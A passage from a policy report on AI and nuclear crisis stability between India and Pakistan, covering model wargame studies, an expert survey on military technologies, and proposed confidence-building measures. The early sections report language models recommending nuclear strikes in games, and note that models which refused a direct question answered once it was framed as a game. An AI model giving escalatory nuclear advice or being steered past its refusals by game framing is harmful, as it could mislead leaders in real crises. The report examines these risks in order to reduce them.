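The language used can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game against a country that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up test using the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English, but was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.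 Touchent did not test Hindi or Urdu, so an Indian or Pakistani officer cannot assume that a model tested in English would give the same advice in either language.

### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with strikingly different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in each of many different crises | Less than 0.01% of answers |
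| Payne | A game of up to 40 turns against another nuclear power | 64% of games |
| Touchent | The last move against a country that could not retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

Counting by game instead of by answer accounts for some of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 decisions between them. Suppose that each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, roughly the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model. The chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game would be:

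1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent

Nuclear use that looks rare in single answers could therefore happen in nearly half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the games were designed. Payne's rules often rewarded escalation, and Touchent deliberately made a launch the winning move, with no risk of retaliation. A figure such as "95 per cent of games" therefore depends as much on the game's design as on the model.

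### Advice to India and advice to Pakistan

In Jensen and colleagues' results, every model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use more often to Pakistan than to India.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use when advising India | When advising Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 35% |
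| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | 14% | 22% |
| All models | 11% | 20% |

Doctrine may explain much of the difference, since India has a no-first-use policy and Pakistan does not. A model that did not account for this would give poor advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the difference a bias, and they have no expert answers to compare it with.

A model that has learned Pakistan's doctrine from public writing may also have absorbed other people's fears and stereotypes about Pakistan. An Indian analyst who used it to predict Pakistan's next move might mistake those fears for independent evidence. In Pakistan, the same model might encourage a nuclear threat because its training text so often describes Pakistan making such threats.

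In one benchmark scenario that is especially close to South Asian worries, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. When the country was the United States and the enemy was China, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat, reasoning that it would set a firm limit without starting a nuclear war. In a war between India and Pakistan, such a threat could instead convince the other side that it had to destroy the remaining weapons immediately.

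### From a game to a military adviser

A military would normally adapt a public chatbot before using it in a crisis, adding its own instructions, classified documents, tools and restrictions, and an officer would decide what to pass on. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own tests, because it may behave differently from the underlying model. AI companies have also released newer models since these studies.

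A model may also respond differently to a game than to a real request. Touchent chose a board game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A nuclear launch in the game is therefore weak evidence that the model would recommend one to a real prime minister. A refusal in an ordinary test offers little reassurance either, because models that refused the direct question answered when the same decision was described as a game.

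The studies provide better evidence of how advice can go wrong before it reaches a leader. A model can produce a fluent argument for a nuclear threat, then a different recommendation a minute later. An aide can unintentionally change the recommendation by mentioning a deadline or a threat to national survival. Automation bias makes officers less likely to query the model a second time.

Payne's finding that models never made concessions would matter most near the end of a crisis. In May 2025, Pakistan's officer had to make the first call on the hotline. A model that interpreted the call as a sign of weakness could have argued persuasively against it. But the models may have made no concessions partly because of Payne's scoring, and nobody has tested whether they would advise a leader to reject a ceasefire that both sides could present as a victory.

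### Experiments with Indians and Pakistanis

Indian and Pakistani experts have taken part in several simulated crises. The Center on Contemporary Conflict's *South Asia Crisis Simulation Exercise 2.0* (2014) describes a first exercise in Colombo in March 2013 and plans for a second. The second would examine how outside powers might manage a crisis. *South Asian Stability Workshop 2.0 A Crisis Simulation Report* (Khan, Wueger and colleagues, 2016) covers that exercise, held in Kuala Lumpur in February 2015, where American, Indian and Pakistani experts explored how a crisis could escalate inadvertently in the air, at sea and on land.

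The Stimson Center ran another India-Pakistan simulation in September 2019, at a workshop with more than 25 analysts, some of them British or Chinese. The two most recent simulations, both of nuclear crises, appear in *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia* (2026) from BASIC, which also published McClafferty's interviews.

Exercises like these are good at revealing problems the organisers had not thought of. They are less useful for measuring the effect of one technology, because a small group usually plays each scenario once. If the players escalate after receiving a false warning, nobody can know what the same people would have done without it.

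Survey experiments can make that comparison, though usually with members of the public. Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui (2021), in *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, surveyed 1,823 people in Pakistan's Punjab province about how to respond to an adversary's provocation. Respondents favoured escalation over de-escalation even when their leader had made no earlier promise to act, so a leader there could face public pressure to escalate.

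A real attack can have a similar effect. Charaniya was running a survey on South Asian territorial disputes when a terrorist attack took place, and so could compare answers from before and after it. Among 1,113 respondents, violence in Kashmir increased hawkish attitudes and sharply lowered opinions of neighbouring states.

These results call for caution about the British findings on automated threats. British respondents were deciding whether to defend a distant ally, whereas Indians might face such a threat just after a militant attack at home, when anger could make them less willing to back down. The Stanford Daily's *Scholar illuminates nuclear arms perceptions at CISAC talk* (2026) reports a similar contrast in survey research presented by a scholar named Koch, in which American and British respondents appeared more restrained than South Asian ones. Koch thought this was probably because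 an attack on Latvia mattered less to the American and British respondents than an India-Pakistan crisis did to people living through it. Some Pakistani respondents also seemed to assume that India had already crossed the nuclear threshold.

The public's survey answers may be a poor guide to what leaders would do. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that most people know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them, which helps explain why their views differ from those of national security elites. The British surveys fit this argument, since automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to members of parliament.

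### What the scenarios leave out

None of the AI studies reproduces the time pressure created by South Asia's short distances. Payne set deadlines in turns, and no simulated missile was in flight while a model worked out its answer. Jensen and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the countries could be swapped, so those scenarios cannot depend on the five minutes a cruise missile might take to cross from India to Pakistan.

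The studies also leave out China as a third player. Payne's games have two sides, though he recommends multi-party crises for future work. The benchmark can put India, Pakistan or China in the decision-maker's role, but its scenarios name at most two states and deliberately exclude present-day alliances. Neither study covers a crisis in which an Indian leader is unsure whether Chinese satellites are guiding Pakistani missiles.

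Payne's rules also named one state as the aggressor. After the Pahalgam attack, India and Pakistan disagreed about which of them was the aggressor. After a militant attack, leaders face an uncertain accusation before any fighting begins, and a model's most important contribution might be to help in assessing who was responsible.

The studies of AI also did not include an outside mediator. In the British surveys, NATO might have joined the war, a very different role from the one the United States played in May 2025. Payne's scoring treated every gain for one side as a loss for the other, so it could not easily represent a ceasefire in which both governments tell their citizens they have won.

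### Designing a better experiment

A better experiment would recruit current or former Indian and Pakistani officials and officers. Teams would play against live opponents and respond to the same militant attack, with disputed evidence about who ordered it. All teams would get the same raw intelligence, but only some, chosen at random, would also receive AI advice. In some games the advice would contain a planted mistake, such as labelling a conventional missile unit as nuclear, to test whether anyone caught it.

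The organisers could then vary one feature at a time, such as how long teams have to respond (two minutes or fifteen), whether an American mediator calls, and whether China is absent or appears to be helping Pakistan. Siddiqui's experiment in *Does Interstate Conflict Affect Attitudes Towards Domestic Minorities?* is a partial model. It gave 7,052 people in India different versions of a hypothetical crisis, with either China or Pakistan as the adversary. It measured attitudes to Muslims, but the same approach would work for measuring support for escalation.

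The hardest problem would be finding enough players. A standard formula estimates how many teams each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams in the two groups that take a particular action:

Teams per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An experiment would need about 80 teams in each of two groups to detect whether AI advice raised the share of teams putting nuclear forces on alert from 20 to 40 per cent. Detecting a rise in actual nuclear use from 5 to 10 per cent would require about 430 teams per group. With five people per team, the first comparison would take about 800 players and the second about 4,300, far more officials than any organiser could realistically recruit.

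Researchers would do better to measure steps that happen more often, such as dispersing launchers, delegating authority or refusing to answer the hotline. They could also run language models through the same scenarios hundreds of times in English, Hindi and Urdu, and compare the results with the human games. Holding the human games in a third country, as the organisers did in Colombo and Kuala Lumpur, would make it easier for Indians and Pakistanis to play against each other. Serving officers might still hide how they would behave in a real crisis, because the other players could one day be their opponents.

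## What each side fears and what the two could agree on

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) surveyed Indian, Pakistani and outside specialists in July and August 2024 to find out what they feared before a crisis. It then held two private meetings of Indians and Pakistanis, some of them current or former officials, in Manama in November 2024 and in Istanbul in February 2025. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio, 2025) reports the results. It was published in April 2025, the month of the Pahalgam attack, so the participants gave their opinions before the two countries fired missiles at each other.

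### How 44 experts scored 11 technologies

BASIC invited 109 people to take the survey and 44 replied, of whom 13 were Indian, 20 were Pakistani and 11 were from outside South Asia. They rated how each technology would affect the two countries' ability to prevent and manage crises, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The questions included whether a technology would provoke an attack, weaken nuclear command and control or shorten the time for decisions. The table gives each group's average.

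| Technology | Prevention: Indians | Prevention: Pakistanis | Prevention: others | Management: Indians | Management: Pakistanis | Management: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
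| Quantum technology for command and surveillance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Missiles with multiple warheads | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Ballistic missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Lasers and other directed-energy weapons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Jamming or hacking satellites | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
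| Destroying satellites | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Quantum technology was the only technology that every group rated above the neutral score of 4. Indians and outsiders gave their lowest scores for crisis prevention to AI for information warfare, which includes deepfakes and automated propaganda. Pakistanis worried even more about hypersonic cruise missiles.

All three groups thought AI for information warfare would do more harm before a crisis than during one. BASIC's tables show this clearly, although its commentary mistakenly reverses the two periods. Respondents thought anti-satellite weapons would do more harm during a crisis, perhaps because losing sight of an opponent is most frightening once fighting has begun.

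### Whose weapons worry whom

Pakistanis were more pessimistic than Indians overall, but mostly about a few technologies. The gaps between their scores for prevention add up to 5 points across all 11 technologies, and 4 of those points come from hypersonic missiles, missile defence and the two kinds of anti-satellite weapon. India is well ahead of Pakistan in all four. The two groups gave identical scores on AI for cyber operations and on AI for command and surveillance.

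Eva-Nour Repussard, who analysed the survey, suggests that these gaps may reflect a bias, with people judging a technology more favourably when their own country has it. If the gaps came only from Indians favouring their own weapons, the outsiders' scores should have been closer to the Pakistani ones. But on all four technologies, the outsiders' scores for prevention were closer to the Indian ones, so Pakistani fear may explain as much of the gap as Indian complacency. That fear may still be justified, since Pakistanis would have to live within range of the weapons.

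Repussard also reports a "maturity-perception effect". Respondents rated how far each technology had developed in India and Pakistan, and the more mature ones tended to get worse scores. People may start out hopeful about an invention and notice its dangers once armies begin to use it, although the survey could not show opinions worsening over time because each respondent answered only once. The type of technology may matter more than its maturity. The two technologies with the best scores, quantum sensors and AI for surveillance, mainly collect and carry information, while most of the others are weapons.

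Missiles with multiple warheads are an exception to this pattern. Respondents considered them among the most mature technologies in both countries, yet Indians and Pakistanis scored them only slightly below neutral. Repussard suggests this is because neither country has much of a lead. If so, respondents worry more about an imbalance between the two countries than about how mature a technology is.

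Enthusiasm for quantum technology faded as people discussed it. Quantum sensors might help a government detect nuclear materials, as well as the underground structures and submarines where a weaker nuclear power can hide its weapons. Participants in Manama also feared that quantum computers would speed up cyber attacks on nuclear command. Some thought India was already ahead.

AI for information warfare was the only technology in which Indians and Pakistanis each thought the other country was more advanced. Governments publicize their missiles but not their propaganda software, so each side sees mainly what it believes the other has done to it. One participant in Istanbul saw a chance for agreement, because two governments that both feel behind might both want limits.

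### How much weight the survey can bear

With so few respondents, chance could produce many of these differences. BASIC did not publish how widely individual answers varied. If they typically fell about 1.5 points from their group's average, the margin of error on a gap between 13 Indians and 20 Pakistanis would be:

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/13 + 1/20) ≈ 1.05 points

Only the 1.3-point gap on hypersonic missiles is larger than that. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes a random sample and BASIC recruited many respondents through its own contacts. People in such networks are probably more open to cooperation than most officers in either army. Respondents could also skip any technology they did not know, so some averages may be based on even fewer answers.

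The list of technologies also missed much of what came next. It put drones under "AI for weapons" instead of listing them separately. BASIC defined hypersonic missiles as those faster than Mach 5, which excluded BrahMos, the cruise missile that worried American officials in May 2025 and flies at about Mach 2.8. The survey is therefore better evidence of what each community fears about the other's progress than of which weapons will cause trouble.

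### Why each side thinks its own weapons are defensive

At the Manama meeting, one participant said their country's work on quantum computing threatened nobody because it was meant only to protect against cyber attacks. A participant from the other country replied that the same technology would make it easier to carry out such attacks.

Repussard and colleagues call the first speaker's attitude a "peaceful/defensive self-image". People who know they mean no harm tend to assume their opponent knows it too. When the opponent reacts with alarm, they conclude it must be hostile or pretending. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made the same assumption in 1983 when he said the Soviet Union had "no need to worry" about a planned missile shield because it knew the United States would never strike first.

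Missile defence has the same effect in South Asia. Pakistanis see India's interceptors as part of a possible first strike, and Pakistan has responded by developing missiles that can carry several warheads. Each side describes its own system as defensive and the other's as a threat.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. A government that builds weapons to feel safer makes its opponent feel less safe, and the opponent's response leaves both worse off. The political scientist Charles Glaser describes the hardest version, in which anything a government does to reassure its opponent also makes its own country easier to attack. New technology makes such cases more common because so much of it can serve either attack or defense. Software that finds how an intruder could enter a network also helps its owner break into other networks.

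Distrust makes reassurance even harder. If Pakistani officers already believe India means harm, they may dismiss an Indian concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, and Indian officers may treat a Pakistani one the same way.

Participants in Istanbul disagreed about whether misplaced fear is the main problem. Some thought it was, and that patient diplomacy could reduce it. Others thought the two countries have a genuine conflict of interests, which makes secrecy and distrust sensible. A Pakistani official who holds the second view has good reason to keep the nuclear threshold unclear, since India might use any clarification to work out how far it could safely go. Preventing accidents is valuable whichever view is right, because a war that neither government wanted would serve neither side's interests.

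### Reassuring Pakistan while arming against China

Indian participants said that India develops these technologies because of China. Even if that is true, it does little to reassure Pakistan, because a missile that can reach China can also hit Pakistan. Indian officials who put themselves in Pakistani shoes, no matter "how hard they pinch", as one participant put it, might still struggle to ease Pakistan's fears without weakening India against China.

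If India promised not to protect its missile bases with interceptors, Pakistan would have less reason to fear an Indian first strike, because India would be more exposed to retaliation. But the bases would also be more exposed to China, which has promised India nothing in return. India could instead let Pakistani observers watch a radar or missile test, but it would not know how much of what they learned would reach China.

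Pakistani participants worried about American technology reaching India, and Indian participants worried about Chinese technology reaching Pakistan. Some people in Istanbul thought that China gives Pakistan less than Indians assume. India cannot easily check this, so its planners prepare for the worst.

Cervasio and Wheeler, who wrote the BASIC volume's introduction, argue that outside suppliers therefore have a duty to reassure as well. China could promise India not to help Pakistan carry out attacks during a crisis, and the United States could make Pakistan the same promise about India. Such promises would be hard to verify. More than a year after the May 2025 conflict, Indian generals still disagreed about whether China had given Pakistan live targeting data.

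### What existing agreements cover

India and Pakistan already have several agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, most of them written with reactors, troop movements and ballistic missiles in mind.

| Arrangement | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on nuclear installations (1988) | Neither side may attack the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January | Cyber attacks on nuclear command; air bases and headquarters that serve both nuclear and conventional forces |
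| Agreement on military exercises (1991) | Advance notice of major exercises; warships keep three nautical miles apart | Drones, cyber operations and satellites |
| Agreement on missile tests (2005) | Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles, including hypersonic ones |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents (2007) | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that could spread radiation or risk a nuclear war | Accidents with conventional weapons, such as India's stray missile in 2022 |
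| DGMO hotline | Direct calls between the two armies' operations chiefs | Authority to agree a ceasefire before political leaders want one |

The 1988 agreement is the oldest and most successful. By January 2025 the two governments had exchanged their lists 34 times without a break, including in years when they were barely speaking. Some of McClafferty's interviewees said the agreement held during the May 2025 conflict and kept both sides away from declared nuclear sites. But neither government would have wanted to spread radiation near its own border, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed to their restraint.

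The agreement forbids actions "aimed at" damaging an installation. If an Indian munition came down in the Kirana Hills because it had run out of fuel, as Chauhan suggested, India would probably not have violated the agreement. The lists also do not settle which military sites the agreement protects, because the governments keep the lists secret and neither can verify that the other has declared everything.

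Pakistan's government said on 24 April 2025 that it could suspend all its agreements with India, after India suspended the water treaty. At least two of the military agreements have survived. McClafferty wrote in March 2026 that both sides were still observing the 1988 agreement. In September 2026 India accused a Pakistani warship of approaching an Indian one at high speed and colliding with it in the north Arabian Sea. India's foreign ministry said that this broke Article 10 of the 1991 agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). India evidently still regards that agreement as binding, since it cited it in its protest.

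It is harder to establish whether the other two agreements are still in force. BASIC's contributors treated the 2005 agreement as still in force when they proposed adding to it in April 2025. The two governments last extended the 2007 agreement in 2017, for five years, so it would have expired in 2022 without another renewal. If it has lapsed, renewing it would be an obvious first step.

Routine contacts have also continued. According to Geo News' *Pakistan and India exchange lists of prisoners* (2026), the two countries used their diplomatic missions to exchange lists of the prisoners they hold on 1 July 2026. Pakistan gave details of 250 people. Officials on both sides can evidently carry out a scheduled task while their leaders refuse to talk, which is a reason to prefer proposals that could become routine.

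### Keeping hackers out of nuclear command

Participants in Manama worried that AI-driven cyber operations could undermine the 1988 agreement. Participants in Istanbul discussed extending it to ban cyber attacks on nuclear command and control. Some also wanted to protect nationally important data centres and the satellites that support nuclear command. Rabia Akhtar and Adil Sultan of Pakistan and Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey of India, who wrote up the proposals, treat extending the agreement as one of the most urgent. They admit that a ban covering satellites and nuclear command would be exceptionally difficult to reach now.

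The annual lists would not work well in cyberspace. A government reveals little by declaring a reactor that satellites can already photograph, but a list of the networks that carry nuclear orders would show hackers what to attack. India and Pakistan could avoid this by banning attacks on any system used to control nuclear weapons, without naming the systems. But then an Indian hacker who damaged a Pakistani military network that carried both conventional and nuclear orders could truthfully say that nobody had told India about the nuclear ones.

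Spying is another problem because each government wants to know whether the other is preparing its nuclear weapons, and would be reluctant to give up a source inside the other's network. A ban that allowed spying would leave the victim unable to tell a permitted intrusion from the start of a forbidden attack. A complete ban on intrusions would be clearer but would give both governments a stronger reason to cheat.

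Neither side could reliably catch the other cheating. Inspectors can visit a reactor, but no government would let its rival search its nuclear command network for hidden software or examine its hackers' computers. Tracing a cyberattack to its source takes time, and the result is often uncertain. Participants also doubted that leaders would rely on such a promise during an intense crisis, when they would need it most.

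The ban could still be useful. An Indian officer who received a plan to disable Pakistan's nuclear communications would have a formal reason to object, and the plan's supporters would have to explain why India should break an agreement it had kept since 1988. McClafferty also proposes, in her chapter of the BASIC volume, that each side tell the other about suspected intrusions and consult immediately. If Pakistan's nuclear communications failed during a crisis, its officers could then ask India about the failure without first accusing it of an attack.

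Pakistan has more to gain from the ban because it has more reason to fear being disarmed. India would gain too, because if Pakistan trusted its communications, it would have less reason to give local commanders authority to fire. Indian officials may object that the ban would not bind China, but a promise made only to Pakistan would leave India free to respond to Chinese hacking.

Extending the agreement to air bases with a nuclear role would address a danger that was more visible in May 2025. India would almost certainly refuse, because Pakistan could protect much of its air force by keeping a few nuclear-capable aircraft at every base, then use the same bases to attack India. Before India would consider the extension, Pakistan would have to move its nuclear aircraft to separate bases, and it might not want to reveal their location.

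### Promising human control

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in Istanbul suggested that India and Pakistan say the same, together or separately. Jensen and colleagues noted that both countries already say in some form that people will stay in control, so the remaining question is whether they could make a clearer promise to each other.

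Some participants thought this politically impossible unless the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council went first. They feared that India and Pakistan would give up technologies that stronger countries remained free to use. The objection is weak for nuclear launch decisions, because neither country is known to want a computer to make them. It is stronger for a wider promise, also discussed in Istanbul, to keep a person in the decision loop in all "AI-enabled warfare". An air defence crew facing dozens of drones might need software that fires faster than a person can approve each shot.

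The two governments could separate the promises and begin with one that only a person can order a nuclear launch. This would have little effect because it would require little of them. Neither could inspect the other's launch software, and even if they could, engineers could alter it afterwards. The promise would also allow a leader to follow bad advice from an AI system, as long as a person gave the order. Participants recognised this problem and worried that such systems might recommend brinkmanship.

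A more useful promise would describe what human control requires. Each government could pledge, for example, not to report a warning to its leaders as confirmed until a second source supported it, and never to let software shorten the time set aside for checking. Outsiders could not verify this either, but officers would have a written standard to train to and could cite it if a superior tried to skip a step.

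India could build on its October 2024 framework for evaluating whether the armed forces' AI is trustworthy, which the Pakistani analysts Yasir Hussain and Dalir Khan discuss in The News. They want bilateral talks on new technology in command and control. They blame India for most of the danger and warn that AI could encourage it to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. Although an Indian official might dismiss the article for blaming India, explaining how India tests its warning software would be a good response.

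Participants also discussed banning fully autonomous weapons from the region. India and Pakistan would have to agree on where the ban applied, but they dispute the territory where such weapons would probably be used. They would also need a definition of "fully autonomous", which a UN group of government experts has struggled to settle. India could not comfortably accept a ban unless China joined, and China's participation would make every other problem harder.

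### Putting cyber and AI on the hotline

The directors general of military operations already talk about firing along the Line of Control. In February 2021 they issued a joint statement recommitting both armies to a ceasefire there. Participants in Istanbul suggested using the same channel to discuss worries about AI and other new technology. Others wanted a separate "cyber-nuclear hotline" so that each side could quickly check whether a threat was real.

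A new hotline would help if the people answering it knew something that army operations officers do not. A director general of military operations can say whether a brigade is moving but may not know what the country's hackers are doing. But officers are more likely to trust a line they use regularly than one that has been silent for years. The armies could keep the existing line and have a cyber specialist join the call when necessary.

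Some calls would be much easier to make than others. An officer could report that a drone had lost contact with its operator and give its last position and remaining flight time, or say that a video of a general announcing an attack was fake. Both messages would help the caller, and events would soon show whether the first was true. Reporting a suspected cyber intrusion would be harder, because the caller would reveal what the country's defenders could detect and perhaps which network mattered most, and the other side would probably deny it.

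BASIC's earlier work on hotlines found that officials avoid them because they suspect the other side will use the call to deceive them and worry that calling will make them look weak. New equipment would not solve either problem. The two armies could reduce the fear of looking weak by agreeing in advance on a list of events that always require a call. An officer reporting a lost drone would then be following a procedure, and a failure to call would need explaining. India's silence after its accidental missile launch in 2022 is the best argument for such a rule.

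The 2005 agreement on missile tests could also cover more weapons. McClafferty proposes adding hypersonic cruise missiles, and ordinary cruise missiles could sensibly be added too, since both countries are buying and testing them. This is among the easiest proposals to verify, because radar and satellites can often detect a test, and governments usually warn aircraft and ships to stay away. It would help only in peacetime, since neither country would give three days' notice of an attack. It also would not have covered India's 2022 launch, which was not a planned test.

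### A joint group of experts

Formal talks between the governments had stopped before the Istanbul meeting. Akhtar, Neog, Pandey and Sultan therefore propose an unofficial joint working group of technical experts and policymakers that would discuss only new technology. They compare it with the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials handled complaints about their arms control agreements from the 1970s.

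Unlike the Soviet and American commissioners, who represented their governments and had treaties to interpret, an unofficial South Asian group could not answer a complaint or commit anyone to anything. The people who know most about India's or Pakistan's nuclear networks would also be forbidden to discuss them.

The group could still prepare material for officials to use if the governments began talking again, and none of it would require secret information. A shared list of definitions would be a start, since participants in Istanbul could not agree on what counts as an "emerging" technology. Experts could also draft hotline messages for a lost drone or a suspected intrusion, then test them in a simulated crisis to see whether the other side understood them.

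Some participants suggested modelling controls on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every country to keep materials for weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Similar rules might make it harder for militants or private hackers to start a crisis with deepfakes, but the Indian and Pakistani participants disagreed about whether they were feasible. Another suggestion was for India and Pakistan to join the existing talks on nuclear risk among the Security Council's five permanent members. This would include China, which an agreement between India and Pakistan alone could not do, but it would depend on five governments that distrust one another.

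All the bilateral proposals need India to agree to talk, but by August 2026 India had narrowed the stated scope of any future talks to terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan governs, according to Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026). An Indian government that offered talks on cyber security would have to explain why it was rewarding a country it accuses of sponsoring terrorism. Steps that need no meeting, such as separate promises of human control or an extra line in a routine notification, are therefore more realistic for now.

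### Relying on outsiders

When India and Pakistan cannot talk, they tend to rely on other governments to pass messages and press for restraint. McClafferty's interviewees said that Pakistan's trust in the United States as an intermediary had weakened after 2019 and that the May 2025 crisis restored it. India's government still denies that anyone mediated.

American help came late and unevenly in 2025, and McClafferty warns against treating it as a substitute for arrangements between India and Pakistan. A future administration might be slower to act or busy elsewhere. By October 2026 the American-led war against Iran was in its eighth month. Iran, one of the governments that urged restraint in May 2025, was also in no position to do so again.

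A mediator's other policies can also affect how each side receives it. In August 2026 the American ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, visited Srinagar and called Jammu and Kashmir an "important part of India". Pakistan disputes India's claim to the region, so it has reason to wonder whether Washington would be impartial. But a mediator doesn't have to be neutral to be useful, and Pakistan has accepted American help in earlier crises without agreeing with American policy.

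### Pakistan's new defence pacts

Some governments that once acted as go-betweens are now Pakistan's allies. In 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan agreed to treat aggression against one as aggression against both, according to Open Magazine's *What is the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement?* (2026). Turkey joined them in a wider pact on 7 August 2026. The summit statement, quoted in *Pakistan-Saudi-Turkey Sign Mecca Defence Agreement* (2026), describes an armed attack on any of the three as an attack on all. India said it would study the consequences for its security.

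The three governments seem to have had the Middle East mainly in mind. *Full text of Makkah defence pact between Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan* (Porter, 2026) reports that attacks on Saudi Arabia by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, sped up the agreement. But the pact's wording could also apply to an Indian strike on Pakistan. India says that attacking militants in self-defence differs from aggression against a state. Analysts quoted in *Mecca Joint Defence Agreement* (Prokerala, 2026) are unsure whether such an attack would trigger the mutual defence promise, and expect that to depend on how the three signatories interpret the pact at the time.

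Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, fears that the pacts could lead Pakistan to miscalculate. He said in September 2026 that they could give it "some kind of an overconfidence" (Rana, 2026, *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*). A Pakistani general who expected Turkish or Saudi help might fight for longer. The pacts could also make India more cautious about attacking, which Pakistan would call successful deterrence. Chauhan had little reason to dwell on that possibility, because he was arguing in the same lecture that India must impose greater consequences on Pakistan for its "proxy war".

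Pakistan's own behaviour is a reason to doubt that its allies would fight India. When the Houthis attacked Saudi cities and oil facilities within weeks of the signing, Pakistan did not want to join any Saudi retaliation, and Saudi Arabia reportedly asked the United States for help. In Business Standard's *An untested promise* (2026), Talmiz Ahmad, a former Indian ambassador to Saudi Arabia, attributes Pakistan's reluctance to its large Shia minority and its wish to stay out of a sectarian conflict. Turkey and Saudi Arabia would have their own reasons to stay out of a war over Kashmir.

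They could help less openly. The pact includes cooperation on intelligence, logistics and weapons production, according to Business Standard's *Mutual defence, intel sharing part of the Mecca defence pact* (2026). Turkey already supplies Pakistan with drones, and in a longer war it could replace any that were lost or pass on information about Indian forces. Indian commanders would then have to judge how much Turkish help amounts to joining the war, as they already do with China.

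Saudi Arabia's position as a mediator is the hardest to predict. It talked to both governments in May 2025, but India may now be less willing to confide in a country that has promised to defend Pakistan. Yet Saudi leaders also have a stronger reason to stop a war before Pakistan asks them to keep that promise. Pakistan, in turn, would find it harder to ignore an ally whose help it was counting on.
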